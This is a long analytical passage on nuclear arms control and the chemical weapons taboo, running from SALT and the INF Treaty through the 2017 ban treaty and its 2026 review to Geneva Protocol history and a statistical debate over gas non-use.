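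The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted each side to two defended sites, which a later protocol reduced to one. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was then fitting its missiles with multiple warheads, up to sixteen in some cases, and the Soviet Union later did the same.

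Missiles with many warheads were the most dangerous weapons of the period by the logic of first strikes. Yet the stability argument failed against them, although it succeeded against ABM defences, which might never have worked. Sceptics about framing would have predicted this, since the missiles plainly did work. The Americans were ahead in the technology and did not want to trade it away, even though many of the experts who opposed ABMs also opposed multiple warheads.

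Few members of the public took part in the debate over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, wrote in 1967 that people seemed to care little about ABMs either way. They became more interested when the Army chose sites near large cities and residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. President Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile bases, and in August 1969 the Senate narrowly approved the system. Local fears therefore helped make the programme politically difficult, though the residents were not necessarily worried about crisis stability.

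### The Freeze and the INF Treaty

Mass protest returned after December 1979, when NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe in answer to Soviet ones. Opposition spread across the continent in 1980. According to the Wilson Center, many members of the public and several European officials believed that the missiles would make a nuclear war in Europe more likely than ever. This was a concern about stability, and it came from large crowds. People evidently grasped a simple version of such reasoning when the missiles were to be stationed near their homes, although Schelling had doubted that it could spread even within governments.

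In the United States, the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, was a defence analyst, and the proposal would have stopped several new weapons that threatened the other side's missiles. Supporters could back the simple demand to stop without knowing any of this. Roughly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but this evidently committed its supporters to very little, since later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

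Doctors supplied much of the humanitarian argument. They described what one bomb would do to a particular city and compared the number of burn victims with the number of hospital beds. American and Soviet physicians founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri.

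It is doubtful whether such images change minds for long. Boyer describes a 1970 test in which two sociologists showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards, but Boyer wondered whether they were like drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and soon speed up again. President Reagan saw *The Day After* before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He accepted the film's depiction of nuclear war but still concluded that the country needed a deterrent, which the film's admirers opposed, and must make sure that such a war never happened.

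The theory of nuclear winter connected the two framings. In December 1983, American scientists published calculations showing that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause harvests to fail far from the war. If so, a country that launched a successful first strike might starve even if nobody fired back. Later models predicted less severe cooling, and nuclear strategists did not rebuild their plans around the idea. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said years later that the research had influenced him, but a politician's memory of his own motives is weak evidence.

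Reagan also disliked deterrence on moral grounds. In March 1983 he asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, and he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against missiles. His reasoning was close to Kosygin's at Glassboro, and specialists in crisis stability objected to the shield as they had to ABMs. Reagan shared the Freeze protesters' horror at nuclear war, but it led him to ask for a new weapons programme rather than a halt. The plan also helped him against the Freeze, since he could now say he had his own way out of the nuclear danger.

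Soviet scientists advised their government to pursue cheaper countermeasures rather than copy Reagan's missile shield, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. This advice casts doubt on the popular theory that the shield forced the Soviet Union into a ruinous competition, at least in missile defence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. The treaty removed the weapons that had prompted street protests in Europe, but historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed to the agreement.

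Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, dates the movement's first effects to early 1981, when West European leaders facing protests at home pressed a reluctant Reagan administration to resume talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. That November, Reagan offered to cancel NATO's planned deployment of these missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

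In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) statistically analysed American decisions during the Cold War and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms talks. His finding covers decisions to seek talks, which may not lead to agreement. A government can agree to negotiate to calm its critics and then offer terms that its opponent will not accept.

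Some campaigners are more critical of their own movement. In *Economic pressures and the INF Treaty*, the activist group NuclearBan.US argues that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984 and that the movement nearly died after Reagan's re-election. The group gives more credit to boycotts of companies that made the weapons. An article in The Nation argues that protesters lost the fight over deployment in 1983 but shaped the terms of the negotiations.

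Supporters of the arms build-up draw the opposite lesson from 1983. The new missiles arrived despite the protests. They argue that this gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own missiles, and that there would have been no treaty if the demonstrators had stopped the deployment. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, dismissed the wider belief that Reagan's hard line brought down the Soviet empire as "conservative mythology". Evangelista credits contacts with Western activists and scientists for some of the moderate Soviet responses.

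The order of events suggests that the protests, the NATO deployment and the new Soviet leadership each deserve some credit for the 1987 agreement. The zero option had been available since 1981, and the Freeze had faded by 1985, so neither can explain the timing. The Soviet leadership, however, had changed. Gorbachev accepted very unequal cuts, and early in 1987 he dropped his demand that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence. The protests help to explain why the offer existed, and the deployment gave Moscow a reason to accept it, but an older Soviet leader had faced the same offer and the same missiles in late 1983 and had walked out of the talks.

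### What became of the treaties

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, saying that it needed defences against smaller hostile states. Relations with Russia were unusually good at the time, but American officials had concluded that the treaty's limit on defences did their country more harm than good. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which had never come into force and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The two countries thus lost their best chance to correct their failure to restrict such missiles in 1972.

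The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and American officials also complained that China was free to build such weapons. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, was the last to end. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

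The Partial Test Ban Treaty has outlasted the later bilateral arms treaties. Stigma may be part of the reason, since few governments would want to explain new fallout to the parents of small children. But the treaty also required less of its members, which could still test underground for decades. The later treaties limited weapons that each side still wanted, and they lasted only as long as both sides thought the exchange was worthwhile.

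President Putin had offered to keep observing New START's central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. President Trump turned him down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026), and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months passed without a new agreement. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

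On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared themselves "committed to maintaining strategic stability". They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no date for the dialogue, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and announced no limits on any weapon. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He said a country needed only about ten, but that cuts on that scale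 were "a hard thing" for him to make.

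## Historical evidence: the campaign for a nuclear ban treaty, 2010 to 2026

The campaign that began in 2010 objected to the bomb itself, unlike the 1950s movement against nuclear testing, which objected to one of the bomb's effects and faded once that effect had mostly gone. The organisers of the later campaign deliberately chose humanitarian framing and secured a treaty that no nuclear-armed state had helped to write. The campaign is therefore a test of the humanitarian account on the weapon that possessors value most.

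### One sentence and three conferences

In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told diplomats in Geneva that they should discuss nuclear weapons in terms of human beings as well as military doctrine. The Red Cross had some authority on the subject because one of its doctors, Marcel Junod, had reached Hiroshima in September 1945. He found few doctors able to work, since the bomb had killed or injured 270 of the city's 300.

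The following month, the NPT's members held their five-yearly review conference. At Switzerland's urging, they agreed by consensus on a final document that expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The five nuclear powers in the NPT accepted this wording, which placed no new obligations on them.

Sixteen governments signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in May 2012, and 159 signed a later version in 2015. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, refused to sign in April 2013 because the text said that nobody should use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances", which would rule out an American nuclear strike in Japan's defence. It signed a redrafted version that October.

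Norway, Mexico and Austria meanwhile organised three conferences on the subject.

| Conference | States attending | Nuclear-armed states among them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | India, Pakistan | Finding that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion |
| Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014 | 146 | India, Pakistan | Call by the chair for a legally binding instrument |
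| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | India, Pakistan, United States, Britain | Austria's pledge to work for a prohibition |

The conferences changed who counted as an expert. Strategists had dominated earlier discussions of nuclear policy, but in Oslo the speakers included doctors, relief workers and climate scientists. They asked how many burn beds a country had and who would drive the ambulances into a radioactive city. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the doctors' group from the 1980s, estimated in 2013 that a war between India and Pakistan could put two billion people at risk of famine. Governments far from any nuclear arsenal could now argue that, as potential victims, they had as much right to be heard as nuclear-armed states.

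Survivors added personal testimony to the figures. Setsuko Thurlow spoke in Vienna, as did people from places where the nuclear powers had tested their weapons, including the Marshall Islands and Australia. Survivors' families have continued to speak out. At the treaty's 2026 conference, Karina Lester, an Aboriginal woman from South Australia, told Democracy Now! that British tests in 1953 had blinded her father.

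Testimony cannot settle how likely nuclear war is, so the organisers in Nayarit and Vienna added sessions on accidents and miscalculation. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute, counted thirteen occasions since 1962 when governments nearly used nuclear weapons by mistake or misjudgement (*Too Close for Comfort*, 2014). Specialists in crisis stability worried about the same incidents but concluded that governments should make their arsenals safer, while the humanitarian camp concluded that luck would not prevent the weapons' use forever.

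In Vienna, Austria promised to help fill "the legal gap" on nuclear weapons and to join efforts to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but no treaty did the same for nuclear weapons. Calling this a gap was a case of grafting, because it presented a nuclear ban as an extension of the existing bans. Austria's promise became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 states eventually endorsed it.

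### Prohibition before elimination

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) organised much of the public side of this work. Doctors and other activists founded it in Australia in 2007, and by 2017 it had more than 400 partner organisations in about 100 countries. It first called for a treaty that would include the nuclear powers and set out how they would dismantle their weapons. After 2010 it turned to a simpler treaty that other states could conclude without the nuclear powers, much as governments had done with landmines.

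The campaign's reasoning started from an objection to the step-by-step process favoured by the nuclear powers, which began with a ban on all tests and an end to the production of bomb material. Each step needed those powers' consent, so they could delay the whole series. John Borrie, in *Humanitarian Reframing of Nuclear Weapons and the Logic of a Ban* (2014), explained how the humanitarian approach gave other states something to do in the meantime. ICAN's director, Beatrice Fihn, argued in *The Logic of Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that prohibition normally comes before elimination. The chair of the Nayarit conference had made the same point earlier: "in the past, weapons have been eliminated after they have been outlawed."

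Campaigners expected the ban to work indirectly, even if no nuclear-armed state signed at first. These states often treat nuclear weapons as a mark of great-power status, and campaigners thought a treaty supported by most of the world would give the weapons a stigma more like that of poison gas. Voters in allied countries would then ask why their governments helped plan nuclear strikes, and banks and pension funds would avoid companies that made the missiles. Leaders might still want the weapons, but would find them harder to base abroad, pay for and defend in public.

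The NPT's 2015 review conference ended without agreement, and supporters of a ban took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2016 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour but stayed away from the talks. On 7 July 2017 the negotiators adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

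Some of the 122 states that voted for the treaty did not join it. Iran has never signed, and Sweden and Switzerland also stayed out. The American defence secretary reportedly warned Sweden that signing would damage military cooperation between the two countries, and Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

### The case for deterrence

Ten days before the committee vote in 2016, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper on the likely effects of a ban, urging them to vote no rather than abstain and to boycott any talks that followed. The paper argued that efforts to delegitimise deterrence would undermine strategic stability and were at odds with the alliance's policies. It also warned that allies that joined a ban might have to stop training for nuclear missions, withdraw from joint planning or close their ports and airspace to American forces. The treaty might also affect countries that never joined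 it, the paper said.

One argument against a ban was that an American promise to defend Germany or Japan with nuclear weapons deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it, and that the promise is less believable if the protected country has outlawed the weapons. The promise may also prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026), a critical account of that year's NPT conference, reports that NATO members argued there that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own because the United States protects them, and that ending the guarantee could lead some allies to build them. If so, a ban could increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

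On the day of the vote in 2017, France, Britain and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. Critics in all three countries also thought the treaty's inspection rules were too weak for a world without nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection, because hidden missiles would be most dangerous after abolition. The treaty's supporters left most details of how to verify dismantlement for later, when a country with nuclear weapons might want to join.

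By 2026 the French government had hardened its position. According to Rauf, who supports disarmament and dislikes the French view, French officials called the treaty destabilising and, at the NPT conference, resisted even a neutral reference to its existence. British diplomats blamed Russian aggression for Europe's insecurity.

Another objection is that the campaign puts more pressure on democracies than on authoritarian states. Survivors can lobby members of parliament in Oslo or The Hague, and journalists there will report it, but nobody can run such a campaign freely in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If stigma works only through public opinion, it could remove American bombs from Europe and leave the Russian ones in place. The Dutch case supports this worry, because the Netherlands took part in the 2017 talks, against American wishes, after a public petition and a vote in its parliament.

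In *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* (2019), Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, sees the treaty instead as a challenge to an international order in which the nuclear powers largely decide whose weapons are legitimate. By this reasoning, the objections in the American paper of 2016 were to exactly what the treaty's supporters hoped to do. All the nuclear powers, including Russia and China, benefit from that order, so a change in what the world regards as legitimate would eventually disadvantage them too.

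Russia has had to respond to such opinion at least once. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, the ban treaty's members condemned "any and all" nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners saw their own language in the declaration. But China and India also had their own reasons to want no nuclear war in Europe, and two years later Russia broadened the conditions for nuclear use in its doctrine. Ritchie explains why the campaign can be worthwhile even if only one side feels the pressure at first. That is less reassuring to a Dutch or Polish official, who would have to live through that period.

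Many states without nuclear weapons reject the idea that disarmament must wait until the nuclear powers feel secure. They accepted the NPT's ban on acquiring the bomb without any such condition. At the 2026 conference, Mexico warned that calls for dialogue among the nuclear powers "may even serve to idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons" (quoted in Rauf).

### Members, allies and money

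The treaty received its fiftieth ratification in October 2020, after about three years, and entered into force in January 2021. Membership has grown more slowly since then, reaching 75 by 2026. This slowdown fits poorly with the theory that a norm spreads faster once about a third of all states accept it. Most of the countries that could join easily may already have joined.

The members include Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its weapons, and South Africa, which built a few bombs and dismantled them before 1994.

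No country under American nuclear protection has joined the treaty, and some have become less willing to engage with it. Norway, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, but no NATO government sent any to the third in 2025. Observers can speak but not vote, and attending does not commit a country to joining. Norway's retreat is the most striking because it had started the series of conferences. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reports that Norway observed in 2022 and 2023, stayed away in 2025 and was absent again when the 2026 review conference opened. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, who had hosted the Oslo conference in the same post in 2013, told parliament that NATO needed credible nuclear deterrence while Russia had nuclear weapons and was using them to threaten Ukraine and its supporters.

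Japan also refused to send an observer in 2026. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that attending "would send the wrong message" (Jiji Press, *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*, 2026). The mayor of Hiroshima replied that staying away was contrary to the survivors' wishes. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the government was also considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. Japan is where one would most expect survivors' testimony to outweigh fear of a neighbour's missiles. Japanese governments have honoured the survivors and supported disarmament education, but they have kept the American guarantee.

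Australia is a partial exception among the allies. The Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki reported before the conference that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would attend as an observer (Kawasaki, *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, 2026).

Campaigners had more success with some investors. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and at the international level. The campaign had predicted this kind of indirect effect, and it occurred in a country whose government had voted against the treaty. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded such companies more than a decade earlier, so investors did not need a ban to act. The trend has since weakened. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German asset manager, relaxed its restrictions on firms that supply the nuclear forces of the five nuclear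 powers recognised by the NPT. Governments are the main customers for these weapons, and they can keep paying for them even if pension funds sell their shares.

### Arsenals and doctrines

All five powers are modernising their forces. Rauf lists American replacements for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, a higher British ceiling on warheads, a new French cruise missile, several unusual Russian delivery systems and new Chinese missile silos. About 100 American bombs remain at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Asagiri cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that the United States and Russia hold about 86 per cent of the world's warheads.

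Nobody can show how large these nuclear forces would have been without the ban. The campaign's supporters can fairly say that Russia's war and China's build-up would have increased the demand for nuclear weapons anyway. Even so, if the humanitarian account is right, there should be some sign of movement toward disarmament, and since 2017 the nuclear powers have mostly moved away from it.

China's language is closer to the campaign's. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and Asagiri, citing ICAN, reports that Xi Jinping said at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". But Xi had used similar words in 2017, and China's arsenal has grown rapidly since. A nuclear-armed state can evidently endorse the humanitarian position without giving up much, as long as abolition depends on everybody else.

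Nuclear-armed states have conceded more to people harmed by their tests. The United States expanded its compensation programme for test victims in 2025. In December 2026, during the ban treaty's conference, the French National Assembly voted to expand support for people affected by French tests in Algeria and French Polynesia, according to ICAN. Victims had campaigned in both countries long before the treaty existed, so it can account for only part of these changes. French politicians could also accept responsibility for past injuries without accepting the campaign's conclusion about future weapons, and France was still among the treaty's fiercest critics.

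### The NPT conference of 2026

In May 2026 the nuclear powers and the ban's supporters met in New York at the NPT's eleventh review conference, where decisions required consensus, and again negotiated the wording of 2010. Russia wanted to replace concern about "any use" of nuclear weapons with concern about "nuclear war", and the later drafts adopted the narrower phrase. The older wording treated even a single small warhead fired at an army in the field as a humanitarian catastrophe, but under the new wording a government could argue that a limited strike was something less than nuclear war. Russia's effort to change the wording suggests that it had come to see "any use" as a constraint, or at least as an embarrassment.

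The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the fourth and last revision. Negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the growth of arsenals, no first use and a successor to New START. They kept a reference to the ban treaty, the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and a weaker passage on humanitarian consequences. They expanded the passages on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and other ways to avoid miscalculation.

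The final draft thus leaned towards stability measures, which the possessors find easier to accept than disarmament. But the negotiators also dropped two provisions on stability. One was a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which Rauf says only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. The other was a passage on the danger of mixing conventional and nuclear forces, where an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Specialists in crisis stability have warned about both problems.

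The conference failed over Iran. By the last day, a single paragraph was in brackets, meaning that delegates had not agreed on it. It included the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran's delegate said that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked Iran and were misusing the conference to justify the attack. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, declined to put the text forward for adoption.

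The humanitarian passages therefore did not cause the failure. The United States said it had been ready to accept the fourth revision, and Russia regretted that the president had not submitted it. Both could accept the weakened humanitarian sentence. The episode is better evidence of how much that sentence had been weakened than of its power to block or produce an agreement.

### The ban treaty's first review

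The ban treaty's members met in the same city six months later. They had no nuclear powers to satisfy, so their declaration was blunt. In it, they attacked the "fallacy" of deterrence policies that "undermine nuclear disarmament and global security", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*.

This was a security argument from states that the humanitarian message had brought to the treaty. To answer Norway and Japan, they had to argue that deterrence was dangerous on its own terms. Their declaration also took up human control, which the NPT conference had dropped. They warned that artificial intelligence in early-warning and command systems increased the danger, and called on the nuclear powers to ensure that people kept control of any decision to use the weapons (洞口, *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに*, 2026, in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which backs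 the treaty).

The same newspaper counted 46 observer states, which can include countries that have signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. One of the conference's nine decisions set up a voluntary mechanism to connect countries harmed by nuclear weapons with countries willing to help. Members had also discussed an international trust fund to support victims and clean up contaminated land, but Arete News reports that they left long-term finance unresolved. They created a committee to work out how a fund would be run and paid for. Their next meeting is due in November 2028.

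Humanitarian framing most directly shapes what the treaty does through victim assistance. An agreement designed for strategic stability would not need to provide for a family in Kiribati whose island Britain used for tests in the 1950s. This assistance is hard to fund because members are trying to repair damage that others did, and the countries that conducted nearly all the tests are outside the treaty, along with most of the richest states.

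Among states without nuclear weapons, the campaign achieved most of what its organisers wanted. It put a ban on the agenda, produced a strong treaty text and gave small countries a part in a debate that the nuclear powers had dominated. But the states that joined gave up little, since few of them wanted nuclear weapons, and states that relied on an ally's weapons stayed out. When Russia's war in Ukraine made that protection seem more valuable, several of those allies moved further from the treaty. This pattern fits the low-military-utility account at least as well as the humanitarian one.

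Nuclear-armed states took the campaign seriously enough to lobby against it, boycott it and fight over its vocabulary, but they have not changed their forces because of it in any way that outsiders can detect. Five years may be too short a time for stigma to affect a weapon central to national defence, but campaigners have not said how long would be enough, or what result would show that they were wrong.

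Even the Arms Control Association, an American organisation sympathetic to the treaty, told the December conference that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". In the association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the ban with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. She asked the treaty's members to press the United States, Russia and China for a freeze on the size of their forces, a successor to New START and continued restraint on testing, most of which would have been familiar to Cold War arms controllers.

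## Historical and statistical evidence: chemical and biological weapons

Supporters of the nuclear ban hoped to give the bomb the stigma that poison gas already had. Governments have condemned gas since 1899, and nearly all of them, including the United States, Russia and China, now belong to a treaty that abolishes it. Chemical weapons are therefore a long-running test of humanitarian framing against a weapon that great powers once held in large quantities. Biological weapons are a useful comparison because an American president gave them up after his advisers heard a strategic argument.

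### From The Hague to Geneva

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, although nobody had yet made a usable gas shell. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, voted against the ban. He said that nobody could yet know whether such shells would be cruel, and that choking men with gas was no worse than torpedoing a ship at night and drowning its crew.

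The United States rejected the ban again at a second Hague conference. But a member of its delegation noticed that others tended to "attach odium to the view adopted by this Commission". In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) takes this remark as an early sign of a norm. The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that the taboo goes back to ancient times, when people considered poison a treacherous way to fight. The Hague delegates banned poison itself with almost no discussion.

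In April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells, Germany could claim it had followed the letter of the 1899 text. All the major powers were soon using gas.

By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, around one per cent of all military deaths, and injured more than a million. About 2 per cent of the American soldiers injured by gas died, compared with roughly a quarter of those hit by other weapons. Defenders of gas concluded that it was the more humane weapon. Opponents called gas cruel but, as Price notes, rarely compared its effects with those of high explosive.

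Many experts expected armies and the public to get used to gas, as they had to bayonets and bombs, according to History News Network. Instead, gas became a symbol of the brutality of the First World War. In a 2013 article on Syria, Price wrote that a key reason for the 1925 ban was the fear that aircraft would drop gas on cities. Propagandists exaggerated this danger, but the fear gave gas a reputation as a weapon of mass destruction decades before the atomic bomb.

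The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It covered only conflicts between states, as Masterson (2021) points out, and allowed governments to make and keep as much gas as they liked. Many governments also attached reservations under which the ban would not bind them against an enemy that broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

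These reservations make the later history hard to interpret. A government that did not use these weapons might have been obeying a humanitarian rule or avoiding retaliation, because the Protocol gave it both reasons.

### The Senate's refusal

The American delegation at Geneva had pressed for action against gas, but the US Senate took almost fifty years to approve the resulting 1925 protocol. The delay was a surprise at the time, since the Senate had approved a treaty with a similar clause in 1922 without a single vote against it. That treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

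By 1926 opponents of the Geneva Protocol had organised. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, chemists, manufacturers and veterans' groups told senators that the United States needed to be ready for gas warfare and that gas was more humane than shrapnel. The Protocol's supporters had expected an easy vote and campaigned much less. The Senate sent the treaty back to committee without voting on it, and President Truman withdrew it in 1947.

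Official policy shifted several times afterwards. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and government adviser on arms control, traced the changes in testimony to senators in 1969, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. The Army's 1956 field manual stated that no treaty in force restricted American use of gas or germs. In 1960 the Defense Department opposed a congressional resolution against first use, saying it saw no reason to single out these weapons. By 1967, however, the State Department considered the Protocol's basic rule part of customary international law.

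The remaining dispute was about tear gas, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The US government called it a humane weapon that police used at home. Meselson replied that American forces had dropped large amounts of it before a bombing raid and before an artillery attack, so it was helping other weapons kill. He also pointed out that when Britain asked other governments about tear gas in 1930, eleven answered that the Protocol covered it.

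President Nixon sent the Protocol back to the Senate in 1970, but the Foreign Relations Committee would not accept his exemption for tear gas and herbicides. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously in December 1974, after President Ford agreed to give up the first use of herbicides in war and most wartime uses of tear gas.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany assured one another that they would observe the Protocol. They bombed cities and sank merchant ships but hardly used gas on the battlefield. Japan, however, used gas against Chinese troops, and Nazi Germany used it for mass murder in extermination camps.

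Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation. In 1943 President Roosevelt said the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. Germany had secretly made nerve gas, far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, later wrote that Allied air power had become so strong by the Normandy landings that starting gas warfare might have had "incalculable consequences for our homeland". The American general Omar Bradley thought even a little gas on Omaha Beach could have made him lose his foothold there.

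Deterrence does not fully explain the restraint on gas, however, since Britain and Germany could also retaliate against each other's bombing and bombed each other anyway. *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), by Richard Price and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, argues that governments treated gas differently from other frightening weapons because the norm against it had marked it as illegitimate before the war. The American campaign against Japan is one of the paper's better cases. By 1945 Japan could not have gassed American cities, and gas would have been useful against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, yet the United States did not use it. Fear of retaliation may have played some part even so, because Japan could still reach China, an American ally.

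Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), argued that military culture mattered more. He compared gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. By his account, governments escalated when a method suited their military's idea of how to win a war, and held back when it did not. Britain's air force believed in bombing, but most British and German army officers had little interest in gas and had prepared poorly for it.

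The norm may have contributed to that lack of interest. According to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, legal limits were at least partly responsible for the low priority Germany gave chemical weapons. If so, Legro's and Price's explanations overlap, because officers had less reason to plan around a weapon their government might never let them use.

Schelling offered a further explanation in a passage that Meselson quoted to the senators. Enemies can imagine many partial limits, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence, but they cannot easily agree on one in the middle of a war. "No gas" is so simple that each side can expect the other to recognise it. On this view, the humanitarian ban helped even governments that did not care about cruelty, because it gave them an obvious limit.

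No single explanation fits every case of restraint, and Price attributes some of it to luck. People then used the restraint itself as an argument against gas. At a Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it in battle, though nobody present knew why he had not.

### A statistical dispute

In 2019 the political scientists Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar tried to settle the argument between norms and deterrence with statistics. They used existing data on twentieth-century wars between states and on how well each side had obeyed the laws of war. Each entry covered one country's conduct towards one enemy in one year, so Iraq's treatment of Iran in 1983 and Iran's treatment of Iraq that year were separate entries.

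They then used factor analysis, which combines several related measurements into a smaller number of scores, and tested how well the scores predicted the use of gas. The measurements included each country's military and industrial strength, and they called their measures of the norm's strength experimental. Because no democracy in the data had used gas on another democracy, they had to adjust the standard regression method, which cannot handle a factor that predicts the outcome perfectly. They concluded that, among states that had chemical weapons, the norm explained non-use better than deterrence did.

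Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, replied that the study had misread its data. The 222 cases it counted as chemical use were actually the pairs of warring countries that earlier researchers had examined. Only 29 of those pairs met the study's own threshold for a confirmed violation. Six of the 29 involved something other than chemical weapons, such as biological weapons or exploding bullets, or rested on an accusation that the original source contradicted.

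That left 23 cases from four wars, 18 of them from the First World War. Only two cases came after 1945, both from the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. The data stopped in 1990, so they left out the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition.

These corrections seriously weaken the study. With only five cases outside the First World War, almost anything that grew during the century could appear to have reduced the use of gas, including tanks, gas masks and nuclear weapons as well as treaties.

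Allison and Herzog also thought the study had neglected military usefulness. Gas works best on people who are crowded, immobile and unprotected, and modern armies try not to be any of these. The Iran-Iraq War was an exception, with long static fronts and massed infantry attacks, and both sides used gas. Allison and Herzog listed verified first uses from 1900 to 2019 and found that use within states had continued into the twenty-first century. Most uses in the previous eighty years had involved attacks on civilians.

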